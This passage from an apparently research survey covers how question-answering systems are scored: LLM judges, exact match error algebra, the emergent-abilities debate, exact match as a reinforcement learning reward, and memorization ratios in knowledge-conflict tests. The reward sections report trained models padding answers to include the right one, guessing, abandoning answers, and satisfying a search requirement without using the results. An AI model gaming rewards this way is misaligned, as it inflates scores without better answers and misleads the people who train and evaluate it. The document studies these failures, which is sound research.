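| Qwen 3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges failed mostly by rejecting predictions that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was a mistake the judge itself had made, so the judges could follow the instructions as long as the reference agreed with their own answer. Plausible wrong references usually caused smaller drops than random ones.

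Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. *Task Matters* (2025), however, suggests that stronger models may make the problem worse, because GPT-5.2 had the largest losses in its tests of conflicts between memory and context. Lee and colleagues' result is more direct evidence about judging, but only for GPT-5.

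If a judge overrules references that are wrong or out of date, the score depends on the facts it learned in training, so two judges with different training data can mark the same answer differently. In tests that deliberately change a fact in the passage, the reference is meant to be false, and a judge that overrules it gives the wrong mark.

#### Cost and repeatability

Cost is now a weak objection to language-model judges for most evaluations. Marking 10,000 answers with GPT-4 cost Li and colleagues about $120. Feng and colleagues put the cost of a judge given reference answers at $0.0008 per answer, or about $6 for HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions. FactForm costs about four times as much. Speed can still be a problem when a program has to mark answers continuously during training.

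Exact match gives the same score every time, but a language-model judge's scores can vary slightly between runs. Two runs of Feng and colleagues' yes/no judge differed on just under 2% of answers. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time, and a panel of judges can share the same mistakes.

A company can also change or withdraw a model it hosts. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that frequent updates made their results impossible to reproduce fully. Researchers can avoid this by using an open model such as Qwen 2.5 72B, keeping a copy and publishing the prompt. Ho and colleagues also had their judges always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness.

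### Where judges and people still disagree

Ho and colleagues broke down the Qwen judge's results by type of answer. There were eight predictions for each question.

| Type of answer | Questions | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 1.00 |
| Number | 42 | 0.90 |
| Name | 58 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 20 | 0.86 |
| Place | 30 | 0.77 |
| Job | 9 | 0.35 |

Two questions about dates and nine about jobs are too few for reliable figures, but the examples show why jobs are difficult. In two cases, the judge and the human marker disagreed about how much of the reference an answer has to cover. When the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", the judge accepted a model's answer of "hip hop artist", but the marker rejected it. The judge also accepted "band director" where the reference was that a teacher "teaches and conducts", and the marker rejected that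 too.

An LLM judge was stricter than people on legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026). The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the other cases, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, for example because it was consistent with the official answer but less specific. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct.

People don't always agree about such answers either. In the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement between the two annotators was at least 0.95 on the mathematics datasets but only 0.85 on HotpotQA. There, the judge agreed with one annotator more closely (0.97) than the other annotator did.

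## What scoring errors do to rankings and to training

A metric that makes mistakes can still rank systems correctly, provided it makes them about equally often for every system. Let *a* be a system's true accuracy, *m* the share of its correct answers that exact match rejects, and *g* the share of its wrong answers that exact match accepts. Correct answers that get a point make up *a*(1 − *m*) of all answers, and wrong answers that get one make up (1 − *a*)*g*, so

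$$\text{EM} = a(1-m) + (1-a)g = g + a(1-m-g)$$

If two systems have the same *m* and *g*, the difference between their scores is the difference in their true accuracy multiplied by 1 − *m* − *g*. The more accurate system therefore scores higher as long as *m* + *g* is below 1, but its lead looks smaller than it is. With *m* = 0.25 and *g* = 0, a true lead of ten points shrinks to seven and a half. If *m* + *g* were above 1, a wrong answer would be more likely to get a point than a correct one, and the ranking would be reversed.

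Exact match can reverse a ranking when its error rates differ between systems. Suppose system A answers 60% of the questions correctly and exact match rejects 10% of those correct answers, while system B answers 70% correctly and exact match rejects 30% of them. If exact match accepts no wrong answers from either system, A scores 54% and B scores 49%. With A's rejection rate held at 10%, B falls behind once exact match rejects more than about 23% of its correct answers.

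This happens even among similar systems. The ten systems with a search component that Kamalloo and colleagues tested were all trained on Natural Questions, yet *m* ranged from 0.22 to 0.31. (Here *g* is zero because the human marking only added to the accepted answers.) EviGen beat FiD-KD on exact match, 51.8% to 50.8%, but FiD-KD was ahead in the human marking, 73.1% to 67.1%. DPR and a system that used the search component Contriever were almost level on exact match, at 45.9% and 46.5%, but nearly eight points apart in the human marking.

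### Answer style as a confound

Fine-tuning (further training on a dataset's own questions and answers) usually lowers *m*, because it trains the model to match the exact wording of the reference answers. A prompted model can infer that wording only from the instructions and perhaps a few examples. In Kamalloo and colleagues' test, exact match rejected over half of InstructGPT's correct answers even when the prompt included examples.

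Differences in exact match scores between a fine-tuned and a prompted system partly reflect how many reference answers each has seen. Exact match also makes training on a dataset look more useful than it is, because some of the gain comes from matching the wording of the reference answers.

One remedy is to mark a sample of each system's answers by hand, estimate the error rates and solve the formula for accuracy:

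$$a = \frac{\text{EM} - g}{1 - m - g}$$

Correcting System B's score of 49 with *m* = 0.30 gives its true accuracy of 70%. But if the sample only shows that *m* is between 0.25 and 0.35, the accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 75%. Each system also needs its own estimate of *m*, because applying the same correction to all of them doesn't change the ranking.

### The threshold effect

Exact match can misrepresent progress even when it makes no scoring errors, because an answer gets a point only if all of it is right. If a reference answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of an exact match is *p*⁵.

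| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an exact match | 3% | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |

If token errors are independent, raising a model's per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% raises its exact-match score on five-token answers from 33% to 59%. This result depends heavily on independence. A model that gets nine in ten answers completely right and every token of the tenth wrong also has 90% per-token accuracy, but its exact-match score is 90%.

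This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which larger language models have but small ones lack, and which can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these abilities seem to appear suddenly mostly because of the choice of metric. If accuracy per token rises smoothly with a model's size, exact match on a long answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply. They acknowledged that treating tokens as independent is an approximation, but thought it matched the published curves.

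Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability to produce four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly when measured by exact match. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that have to change to reach the right answer. Small test sets had also hidden some of the smaller models' ability. A model with *p* = 0.3 gets a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will most likely score zero on 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

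Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under just two metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice score that is also all-or-nothing.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that popularised the term, had already considered whether exact match explained the jumps. It rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained, so it concluded that exact match was "not a complete explanation". But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve, and Schaeffer and colleagues list one version of ROUGE among the metrics that can produce a jump.

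Other critics objected to the replacement metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487. The correct answer is 9724, so the model is one token away but off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated only weakly with exact match.

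*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection to the Brier score, the squared error of a model's probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of the same option scores 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

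These objections show that a smoother metric may measure something less useful. Exact match is the appropriate score for someone who needs the right sum, but it may still rise suddenly while the model improves steadily.

Later work suggests that some jumps have other causes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition, varying only the random starting conditions at each size. At many sizes the results fell into a high cluster and a low one, so a single run at each size could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on chance. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), by contrast, found that a smooth average over all the training data concealed many abrupt changes on parts of it.

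The threshold effect is probably modest for the question-answering datasets, because most of their reference answers are only a few words long. In the simple model, it can't reverse a ranking, since a higher *p* always gives a higher *p*⁵. It mainly makes the size of an improvement hard to interpret.

### Exact match as a reward

Researchers also use exact match to train systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training makes the choices in its better-rewarded attempts more likely. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used this to teach language models to answer questions with a search engine. Each attempt has four steps:

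1. The model reasons in writing and, if it lacks a fact, writes a search query.
2. A program runs the query and adds the passages it finds to the text.
3. The model carries on, searching again if necessary, until it gives a final answer.
4. The program compares that answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

Only the final answer can earn a reward, so a good query that leads to a wrong answer earns nothing. Jin and colleagues decided against a trained reward model partly because it would require more computation and partly because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training.

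Errors in exact match misstate a system's accuracy, and when exact match is used as a training reward, they also change the system itself. According to the formula, a model can get a higher reward by becoming more accurate, by lowering *m* or by raising *g*, and training doesn't distinguish between the three.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used an exact-match reward to train Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue and tested it on seven datasets. Before training, the model averaged 9.2% by exact match and 14.6% by containment match, so over a third of the answers that contained the reference failed exact match. After training, the scores were 27.1% and 30.0%, and only about a tenth of such answers failed. The model had become better at finding answers, but exact match almost tripled while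 containment only doubled, so part of the gain in exact match came from leaving out extra words.

### Does partial credit work better?

An exact-match reward gives a weak model very little to learn from. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that has the model attempt each question several times and compares the rewards within that group. For attempt *i*, the training signal is

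$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If every attempt gets zero, the group provides no signal. At the start of training, fewer than 5% of the attempts were exact matches. With five attempts per question, at least 78% of the groups would then contain no match, assuming that attempts at the same question are independent. F1 can still separate a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one.

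Jayadas and colleagues compared the exact-match reward with plain F1 and with a rule based on *ReSearch* (2025), another system that learned to search by reinforcement learning. Their version of the rule gives a reward equal to the F1 score, or 0.1 if F1 is zero but the model has followed the required format. They trained three times with each reward, and exact match came last every time.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had also found in *R1-Searcher* that F1 was a better reward than exact match, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a different training method. But Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that exact match beat plain F1 in Search-R1's set-up. F1 did better only after they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model did not search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer.

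The table shows the average exact-match score, in percent, after training with each reward. The extra rule is the format reward in the work by Jayadas and colleagues, and the two deductions in the work by Xu and colleagues.

| Study and model size | Exact match | Containment | F1 | F1 with extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 7B | 36.3 | 50.5 | 53.0 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, 7B | 42.2 | – | 39.1 | 42.9 |
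| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 29.7 | – | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B | 27.1 | – | 30.5 | 30.7 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, since Song and colleagues used three test sets and the others used seven.

In each study, the same one of the two basic rewards gives better results on both exact match and F1. The models that Xu and colleagues trained on exact match also had higher F1 scores than those trained on F1, while in the other two studies the models trained on F1 also had higher exact-match scores than those trained on exact match. Using a metric as the reward is therefore not necessarily the best way to raise it.

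The conflict between the studies probably has more to do with whether models finish their answers than with how the rewards treat wording. In Jayadas and colleagues' test on multi-hop questions, models trained with exact match as the reward failed to complete 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the format reward. Among completed attempts with two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate.

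In Xu and colleagues' experiments, only the models trained on plain F1 stopped answering. When their scores collapsed, their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both score zero, so the model skips the work of answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also scores both as zero, and F1 gives partial credit for a partly right answer. Jayadas and colleagues also used a plain F1 reward with no safeguard against this, and their models didn't collapse. Xu and colleagues didn't test exact match with the two deductions, so the small lead of their improved F1 reward at 7 billion parameters may come from the deductions alone.

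Song and colleagues' large gap may have a similar cause. They report that training on F1 improved the average by up to 52.6%, a relative figure for a rise in the containment score from 39.7% to 60.6%. On HotpotQA, the model trained on exact match scored only three points lower by exact match than the model trained on F1. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 29.0% against the other model's 55.4%, and its F1 was 30.0%. The answers that failed exact match therefore shared almost no words with the references, which suggests they were missing or completely wrong rather than worded differently. The reward scales also differed, with −1 for a failed exact match and 0 under F1 for an answer with no shared words.

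None of these experiments is conclusive. Jayadas and colleagues calculate a 1 in 27 probability that one particular reward would come last in all three runs by chance, but the probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 1 in 9. One of their exact-match runs also caught up considerably with longer training, so the exact-match reward may just work more slowly on a small model.

### Padding, hedging and guessing

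The rewards also differ in how much they encourage a model to add words. Suppose the model has narrowed the answer down to two one-word names, and the more likely one is right with probability *q*. Under exact match, its best choice is to give only that name, for an average reward of *q*. Under F1, giving both names scores 2/3 whichever is right, so giving both is better when *q* is below 2/3. Under containment, giving both names always gets the full reward.

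Song and colleagues found that the containment reward often led to this kind of padding, with long responses that included the correct answer among irrelevant information. The effect on the final scores was limited. On HotpotQA, the gap between containment and exact match scores was 11.6 points for the model trained on containment and 7.4 for the model trained on F1, but the two models had similar gaps on the other two test sets. Song and colleagues' format rules, which allowed only a short final answer, may have reduced the padding.

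Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the same behaviour to exact match in *ZeroSearch*, which uses a language model in place of a search engine during training. They write that exact match led to excessively long answers in preliminary experiments, because a longer answer was more likely to include the correct one. This can't be right for exact match as they define it in their evaluation, since any extra word that survives normalisation makes the answer score zero. Their description fits a containment reward. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on F1 gave answers about 18% longer than those trained on exact match.

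All of these rewards encourage guessing. A wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of success is worth making. F1 can even reward a wrong guess that shares a word with the reference.

Rewarding format makes the average reward still harder to interpret. In one set of runs by Jayadas and colleagues, F1 with a format reward reached the highest reward during training, 0.358, compared with 0.216 for exact match. But its best exact-match rate during training was 20.5%, the lowest of the three reward types. The average reward can therefore rise because more of the wrong answers are in the right format.

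### Judges as rewards

A language-model judge can reward a correct answer in any wording. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced an F1 reward with the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and report much better performance. Their best system answered 71.1% of the test questions correctly, up from 61.4% for their starting system, but they had also changed the training method, filtered the training data and let the system recover from errors during the test.

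A related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the test, and the two judges agreed on 97.6% of answers. This agreement is reassuring about the cheaper judge, but it also means the system trained on almost the same measure that later scored it. If the system had learned to exploit a mistake that both judges make, its test score would have risen without its answers improving. Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, which makes a large effect like this less likely.

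A judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference would also give misleading rewards. *EG-GRPO* (2026) tries to prevent this by prompting the judge to extract the final answer and then compare it with the reference. The prompt forbids solving the problem or arguing for a different answer.

Many systems still train on one measure and report another. Sun and colleagues train on F1 and test by exact match, as does *MemSearcher* (2025), while *SearchGym* (2026) trains on F1 and tests with a judge. Extra words that only slightly lower an answer's F1 reward in training can reduce its exact-match score to zero without changing a judge's score, so the choice of test can favour one training reward over another.

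Some rewards also depend on whether the model searched. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, reduces the reward for an exact match if the model used a search, to encourage it to try its own knowledge first. One of the reward functions in AgentFly's *Question Answering Rewards* instead gives no reward unless the model has used a tool. According to its description, a wrong answer then earns 0.1 and a correct one earns 1, but the code returns the F1 score. Neither rule checks where the answer came from, so a model can run a search, ignore the results and still get the reward for an answer it remembered.

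## Counting answers from memory and from context when the two conflict

Suppose the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage says that the country declared war on Germany. If a model answers "Germany", even a better scoring rule than exact match can't show whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's memory.

Longpre and colleagues edited the passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. A model that answers "Taiwan" has used the passage, while one that still answers "Germany" has almost certainly relied on its training.

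### Replacing the answer in the passage

This method, entity substitution, has four steps:

1. Select questions whose reference answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. Keep those that the model answers correctly, by exact match, when it sees the original passage.
3. Replace every occurrence of the answer in the passage with a substitute. In the main version of the test, this is a random answer of the same type from the same dataset.
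4. Ask the question again and use exact match to sort the new predictions into original, substitute and other.

If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the model never gave the original answer, and a ratio of 1 means that it never gave the substitute.

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested T5 models they had trained on Natural Questions. These models rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. On questions whose answers occurred in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio was also higher for models trained with a worse search component, which supplied less relevant passages, probably because these models had learned that the passage often doesn't contain the answer.

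An extractive model had a ratio close to zero, because it can only copy from the passage. But at least 15% of its predictions were neither the original answer nor the substitute, even though it had answered all these questions correctly before the edit.

Longpre and colleagues also found that adding edited passages to the training data reduced the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Exact match on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the benefit was not limited to edited passages.

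Step 2 of the method doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer or read it in the original passage. On development questions whose answers didn't occur in the training data, the ratio was only 1.5% even before the remedy, perhaps because the model had little to remember.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio ignores every prediction in the "other" group. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with edited passages:

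| | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 600 | 250 | 150/750 = 0.20 |
| Model B | 15 | 60 | 925 | 15/75 = 0.20 |

Model A gives the passage's answer to 60% of the questions and Model B to only 6%, but they have the same ratio. Model B's ratio is much less certain, with a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points, compared with ±3 for Model A.

The "other" group also contains answers that exact match failed to recognise. Longpre and colleagues read 40 predictions in this group from the main version of the test. Nineteen were invented answers that did not appear in the passage, and seven were irrelevant text from it. But three were the original answer in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were the substitute in different words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

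If the same proportions held for Model A, moving those answers to the right groups would barely change its ratio, from 0.20 to 0.21. Model B's would rise to 0.32, because so many of its predictions are in the "other" group. (With only eight reworded answers in the sample, these figures are rough.)

Rejected paraphrases don't necessarily bias the ratio. Let *O* be the number of answers that really come from memory and *S* the number that come from the passage, and let exact match reject a share *m*ₒ of the memory answers and *m*ₛ of the passage answers. The measured ratio is then

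$$\frac{O(1-m_o)}{O(1-m_o) + S(1-m_s)}$$

If exact match rejects the same share of answers from memory and from the passage, the ratio of memory answers to the total doesn't change. With 200 answers from memory and 800 from the passage, the ratio stays at 0.20 even if exact match rejects 30% of both. But if it rejects half of the memory answers and a tenth of the passage answers, it counts 100 and 720, and the ratio falls to 0.12.

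Exact match quite likely misses different shares of the answers from memory and the answers from the passage. A model that answers from the passage can copy the substitute answer exactly as written, while one that answers from memory may use another name for the original answer. In that case, exact match makes models look more faithful to the passage than they are.

### Responses that contain both answers, or neither

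A chat model might reply, "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States actually fought Germany." Exact match puts this reply in the "other" group, and containment match finds both answers in it.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by using a multiple-choice test. The model picks the answer it remembers, the conflicting answer or "uncertain". The memorization ratio is the share of remembered answers among all responses except "uncertain".

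The researchers also checked each model's answers from memory. They asked the question without a passage and had the model write background information supporting its answer. They kept the question only if the model gave the same answer when shown that background. An answer from memory could still be wrong. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

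Multiple choice removes errors caused by wording, but it changes the task. The options include the remembered answer, so the model may choose a name that it wouldn't have produced unprompted. It also can't invent a third answer, which was the most common kind of "other" prediction in Longpre and colleagues' sample.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) keeps free-text answers and reports two rates. Context recall measures how often the response agrees with the passage's answer, and parameter recall measures how often it agrees with the model's answer from memory. The memorization ratio is parameter recall divided by the sum of the two rates. The table gives some results in percent. MQuAKE is a set of multi-hop questions about facts that researchers have altered.

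| Model and questions | Context recall | Parameter recall | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 46.2 | 58.6 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 43.9 | 34.1 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MQuAKE | 18.7 | 17.9 | 48.9 |

Mistral's two recalls add up to 104.8%, so at least 4.8% of its responses counted for both sources. Llama 3's ratios on the two sets of questions are about five points apart, but at least 63% of its responses on MQuAKE matched neither source, compared with at least 22% on Natural Questions.

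The separate rates also show why a ratio changes. The paper introduces CK-PLUG, a method for steering a model towards the passage or towards its memory. On one set of questions, steering Llama 2 7B towards the passage lowered its memorization ratio from 28.8% to 11.4%, mostly because parameter recall fell from 28.1% to 9.2%. Context recall rose only from 69.7% to 71.5%, so the large drop in the ratio did not reflect a similar improvement in reading.

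### When the passage doesn't contradict memory

Besides contradicting what a model has learned, a passage can repeat it, add to it or be unrelated to it. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces EchoQA, a benchmark built around these four relations. In the paper's example, the model has already learned that the earth is spherical.

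| Relation | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The earth is spherical. | What shape is the earth? |
| Complementary | Z-man was born on earth. | What shape is the planet Z-man was born on? |
| Conflicting | The earth is flat. | What shape is the earth? |
| Irrelevant | The earth orbits the sun. | What shape is the earth? |

They use the memorization ratio only for conflicts. For the other relations, they report accuracy and the unknown ratio, the share of questions on which the model chooses "unknown". The memorization ratio would leave these responses out.

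On biology questions about invented organisms, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36.5% of the time without a passage and 59.9% of the time with a complementary one, even though that passage and the model's memory together contained everything needed to answer. The rate fell to 8.1% when the passage also stated the facts already in the model's memory. GPT-4o therefore seems to have searched the passage for the whole answer and chosen "unknown" when part of it was missing. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, chose "unknown" less often with the complementary passage (46.1%) than without a passage (65.8%).

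A high unknown ratio isn't always bad. If a question is about an organism that doesn't exist and the model is given no passage, "unknown" is a sensible answer. The ratio therefore means little unless the evaluator also knows whether the model could have worked out the answer.

### Conflicts in multi-hop questions

A model can answer one step of a multi-hop question from memory and another from the passage. Suppose someone edits the Mother Love Bone paragraphs so that Andrew Wood's former band is Nirvana instead of Malfunkshun. A model may identify Wood from memory as the singer who died before the release of "Apple" and use the paragraphs only to find his former band. It answers "Nirvana", and the test counts this as an answer from the passage.

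Cheng and colleagues deliberately made models combine memory and context. They asked each model the single-hop questions that make up MuSiQue's questions, then supplied paragraphs only for those it couldn't answer, so it had to rely on memory for the rest. Every model did better when the text contained all the facts.

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tried to prevent models from answering any step from memory. They kept MuSiQue's questions but had a language model replace the answer to each step with an invented one and rewrite the paragraphs to match. They then added paragraphs with plausible chains of facts leading to wrong answers. The table shows exact match scores in percent.

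| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| Altered paragraphs | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Altered paragraphs and false chains | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| Question only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the paper's main results, Gemini's score with the false chains is 44.3% instead of 47.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.9% on the original MuSiQue and 40.3% on the full CRiT-QA, and GPT-4o scored 47.7% and 39.6%.

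The scores of zero show that models can't produce the new answers without the text. Stricter matching doesn't explain the lower scores, because Gemini's F1 fell by 12.0 points when the paragraphs changed, more than its exact match score did. The model may have given the original answer, misread an unfamiliar name or answered wrongly because the paragraph was badly rewritten. Exact match against the new answer counts all of these as wrong, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model answered from memory.

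Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, found a similar gap in newer open models. They paired each question with a true passage and a counterfactual one, and made a copy of each passage without the key information. A model succeeds on a pair if it answers correctly from the full passage and declines to answer from the incomplete copy. Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 70.7% of the pairs with true passages and 34.8% of those with counterfactual ones. It was almost as good at deciding when to answer with counterfactual passages (69.7%) as with true ones (75.7%), so the difference came mostly from the answers it gave.

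Other recent benchmarks extend the method to new material. *ReCon* (2026) adds counterfactual passages to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) builds false chains that run through a table, a text and a graph of facts. *MAGIC* (2025) tests conflicts between two passages, some of which take several steps to detect. Conflicts between passages can't show whether a model answered from memory or from the text, because it can find either answer in the text.

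### How often wrong answers come from memory

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the wrong answers came from memory. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones, making ten versions of each. Human annotators checked the questions and the rules for replacing facts, such as the rule that the parts of a sum must still add up to the total.

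All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions (2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6) were the original, factual answer. Familiar names seem to help models reason about a text even when they don't recall the answer.

These percentages aren't memorization ratios, because they leave out the questions the models answered correctly. The test also differs from entity substitution, because once all the names have changed, little in the text points to the original facts. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of names and numbers they replaced, accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became entirely fictitious. This suggests that mixing familiar and false facts itself makes the questions harder.

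Answers were scored by exact match first, and a language model judged those that did not match. The model's judgments agreed with human judgments on all 200 answers that people checked. A model used as a judge can reject a reference answer that contradicts its training data, but that data is unlikely to contain anything about an invented person, so fictitious names probably make the judge more reliable in such tests.

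### The effect of instructions

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, in percent. For the middle column, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. The last column comes from a smaller test on 100 of the questions, where the model was told in the prompt to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

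| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

All five models gave the false answer practically every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. Changing the instruction therefore switched GPT-5.5 from relying almost completely on the document to relying almost completely on memory. Readers can learn very little about a model from a memorization ratio without the prompt that produced it.

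GPT-5.5 also switched answers more often when the subject was less popular. After giving its own answer, it switched to the false one on 94.6% of the questions about the least popular subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular.

The scoring was a simple search for the names, which Jeripity Venkata admits can miss short surnames. DeepSeek's figure in the middle column is 53.4%, but the other 46.6% of its responses were not all answers from memory, because 25.5% of its responses contained neither answer.

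### Unnatural passages

If an edited passage no longer makes sense, it may be reasonable for a model not to rely on it. When Longpre and colleagues had people assess their edits, the substitute fitted the sentence grammatically in 84% of the passages, compared with 98% for the original answers. Readers picked the substitute as the answer in 82% of the edited passages and the original answer in 91% of the unedited ones. Even a careful reader who trusts the passage would therefore not always give the substitute.

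Newer automatic methods can also leave traces of the original. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), another substitution dataset, acknowledges that it doesn't update pronouns and abbreviations that refer to the replaced name.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with a passage in which London replaces Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States but still has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." They therefore compared substituted passages with new ones that ChatGPT wrote to support the false answer. The models often answered from memory when given the substituted passages but mostly gave the false answer when given the new ones. With two new passages and no other evidence, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

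The ratio also depended on which passages the model was given and in what order. With one passage supporting its memory and one contradicting it, GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%. Llama 2 7B's was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. These models are from 2023, but in any comparison of ratios from tests with different passages, the passages could account for some of the difference.

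Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of passage to coherence. But the new passages also include support for their answers. One cites the French government's website to support the claim that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences had no such support, and the models still accepted most of them when given only the sentence and the question. Those models were newer, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that leftover clues to the original answer make a model resist the new one more than a lack of supporting detail does.

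### When a model should trust the passage

Shaier and colleagues argue that a relevant passage should always take priority over memory, because a model's training data goes out of date. This rule is reasonable for a system that answers questions about a company's own documents, but less convincing for one that searches the open web, where a passage may be false or malicious.

Longpre and colleagues tested some implausible passages, including one in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter, and they acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt them. When they replaced a date or number with a name, their model kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. These answers count as memorization, even though it is sensible to reject a name where a date or number belongs.

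*Task Matters* therefore defines the correct source as the one the task calls for. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it made the opposite mistake of answering from memory, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge implausibly than when the two agreed.

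GPT-5.5 did much better at ignoring Jeripity Venkata's false sentences when told to use its own knowledge. It is a newer model, but the tests also differed. *Task Matters* used multiple-choice questions with full passages. Its plausible contradictions came from real sources, so they were probably harder to dismiss than a single unsupported sentence.

The memorization ratio doesn't show which source a model should have trusted. If a model always follows the passage, it correctly names Otto Preminger as the producer of *The Cardinal* and wrongly names Néma as the capital of France, but its memorization ratio is zero in both cases.

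## Measures of context use that do not depend on a conflict

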